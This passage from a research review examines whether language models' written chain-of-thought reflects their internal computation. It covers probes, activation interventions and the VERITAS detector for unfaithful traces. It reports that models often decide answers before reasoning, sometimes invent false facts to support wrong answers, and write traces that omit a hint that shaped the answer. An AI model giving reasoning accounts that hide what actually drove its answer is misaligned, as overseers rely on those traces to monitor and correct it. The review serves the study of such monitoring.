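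The graph-planning results raise another doubt about early answers. The models scored close to zero on ProsQA without a trace and above 94% with one. Yet in one published example, the lens gave the correct answer a high probability after a single step, with more than 30 steps still to come. If one step had been enough to settle the answer, the models should have done better without the rest of the trace. Li and colleagues argue that traces can be most useful where they are least informative about timing. The overall correlation between agreement and benefit from writing a trace was −0.42, but it was +0.09 without ProsQA.

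A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In a trace of Euclid's algorithm, a probe might detect from the activations that 252 is even, although no step of the algorithm depends on this. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

Experiments on Gemma-2 9B in *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* combined probes with such an intervention. The probes showed that the model had often decided on an answer before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards a different answer changed both the reasoning and the final answer, so the early answer could influence what followed, at least in Gemma. The model sometimes invented false facts to support a wrong answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso also predicted models' answers from the activations at the last token before the trace,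 in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the direction that corresponds to the answer's token from the activations. In the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this changed whether the answer was right in 11 of 20 ProsQA problems, the largest effect they found. But in some cases the model then wrote "wumpu" for "wumpus", or repeated fragments of the answer until the text became incoherent. Removing the direction had damaged the model's ability to write the word, so a change from right to wrong doesn't show that the early commitment had determined the answer.

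Changing a model's activations can lower its accuracy even when the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, so a control can help. *Bypassing the Rationale* proposes overwriting the activations at the trace's tokens and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from matched control changes. Only the extra loss counts as evidence that the answer depends on the trace.

### State tracking inside the network

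In the five-ball task, a model that actually works through its trace should represent the current row internally after each shuffle. If two different lists of shuffles both end in ADEBC, the model should process any further shuffles in the same way after either list. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports automata of this kind inside transformers that write intermediate steps. The internal states of these transformers follow the states of the algorithm, as the written steps do in a valid trace.

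*LLMs faithfully and iteratively compute answers during CoT* (Keito Kudo and co-authors, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for calculations with several steps. The GPQA-Diamond results for DeepSeek-R1 also suggest this, since the answer became readable gradually as the model wrote. The model does not appear to have had the answer from the beginning in any of these cases.

Researchers can sometimes check the internal algorithm directly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add whole numbers and verified both its algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, including rare edge cases. They did not need a written trace. But their model did only addition, while the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku captured just a small part of what that model does.

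### Can a sequence of steps describe parallel computation?

Barez and colleagues argue that the mismatch between text and computation comes from the transformer's design. A trace presents steps one at a time, but the network does many things at once. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, it might recall the answer as a fact, recognise an entry in the multiplication table and carry out the division, all in parallel. The text can describe at most one of these routes. If something blocks one route, another may still produce the same answer. The researchers conclude that a trace isn't enough to explain an answer unless causal tests support it.

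They are concerned that many researchers skip those tests. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

The argument is strongest for short problems that the network can solve within one token, and weaker for long calculations. Suppose a network works out 252 mod 105 by three parallel routes, writes 42, and then uses the written 42 in the next line. The trace omits the three routes but correctly shows the value the network calculated and how it used that value. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can leave out detail as long as it includes the causally important parts, so a trace can be faithful without describing the parallel work within a step. It becomes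 unfaithful if the network reaches the answer by a route that bypasses the written 42 and the trace omits that route.

Barez and colleagues discuss the opposing view that the trace is a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and allow that this may be true in some cases. They recommend assessing faithfulness task by task. They also note that most of the evidence for their account of the transformer comes from smaller models, such as one with 7 billion parameters.

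### Detecting bad steps from internal signals

If right and wrong steps, or faithful and unfaithful ones, leave different patterns in the activations, a program could learn to recognise them. One approach uses attribution graphs. Zheng Zhao and co-authors build a graph for each written step, treat it as a record of the computation behind that step, and look for structural features that indicate an error. Another group compares a graph of the model's internal reasoning with a graph built from its text. These descriptions come from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, who developed a third method, VERITAS, in October 2026:

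1. They take two traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and feed both to a model.
2. They divide each trace into five stages and find the average difference in activations at each layer and stage.
3. They translate these differences into words with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates what an activation will make the model say later. Words linked to faithful traces include "provided", "statement" and "assess".
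4. They measure how closely a new trace's activations match these words, and a simple classifier decides whether the trace is faithful.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Traces | Source of the labels | Activations from Qwen3-4B | Activations from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
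| BonaFide (questions with a misleading hint) | Whether the trace admits relying on the hint | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | Expert annotators | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| LogiQA (deduction) | Expert annotators | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Expert annotators | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedical questions) | Expert annotators | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 73.7% |

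VERITAS improves substantially on the best competing method, which averaged 65.5% with Qwen and 64.4% with Llama. It is still wrong about a quarter of the time on average, and more often on the biomedical questions.

The labels also limit what these figures mean. BonaFide includes only traces whose answer followed the hint, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint omits something that influenced the answer. That is good evidence of unfaithfulness, but it covers only that omission. The other labels depend on human judgement, and some are for traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models' activations are not public, so the annotators can't have compared these traces with the computation behind them.

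VERITAS doesn't make that comparison either. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces and four wrote the others, but Wang and colleagues took all the activations from Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B as they processed the finished text. In most cases, the activations therefore come from a model that didn't produce the answer. They can show how an unfaithful trace affects another model that processes it, which may be enough to flag suspicious text, but not where the original model's computation differed from what it wrote.
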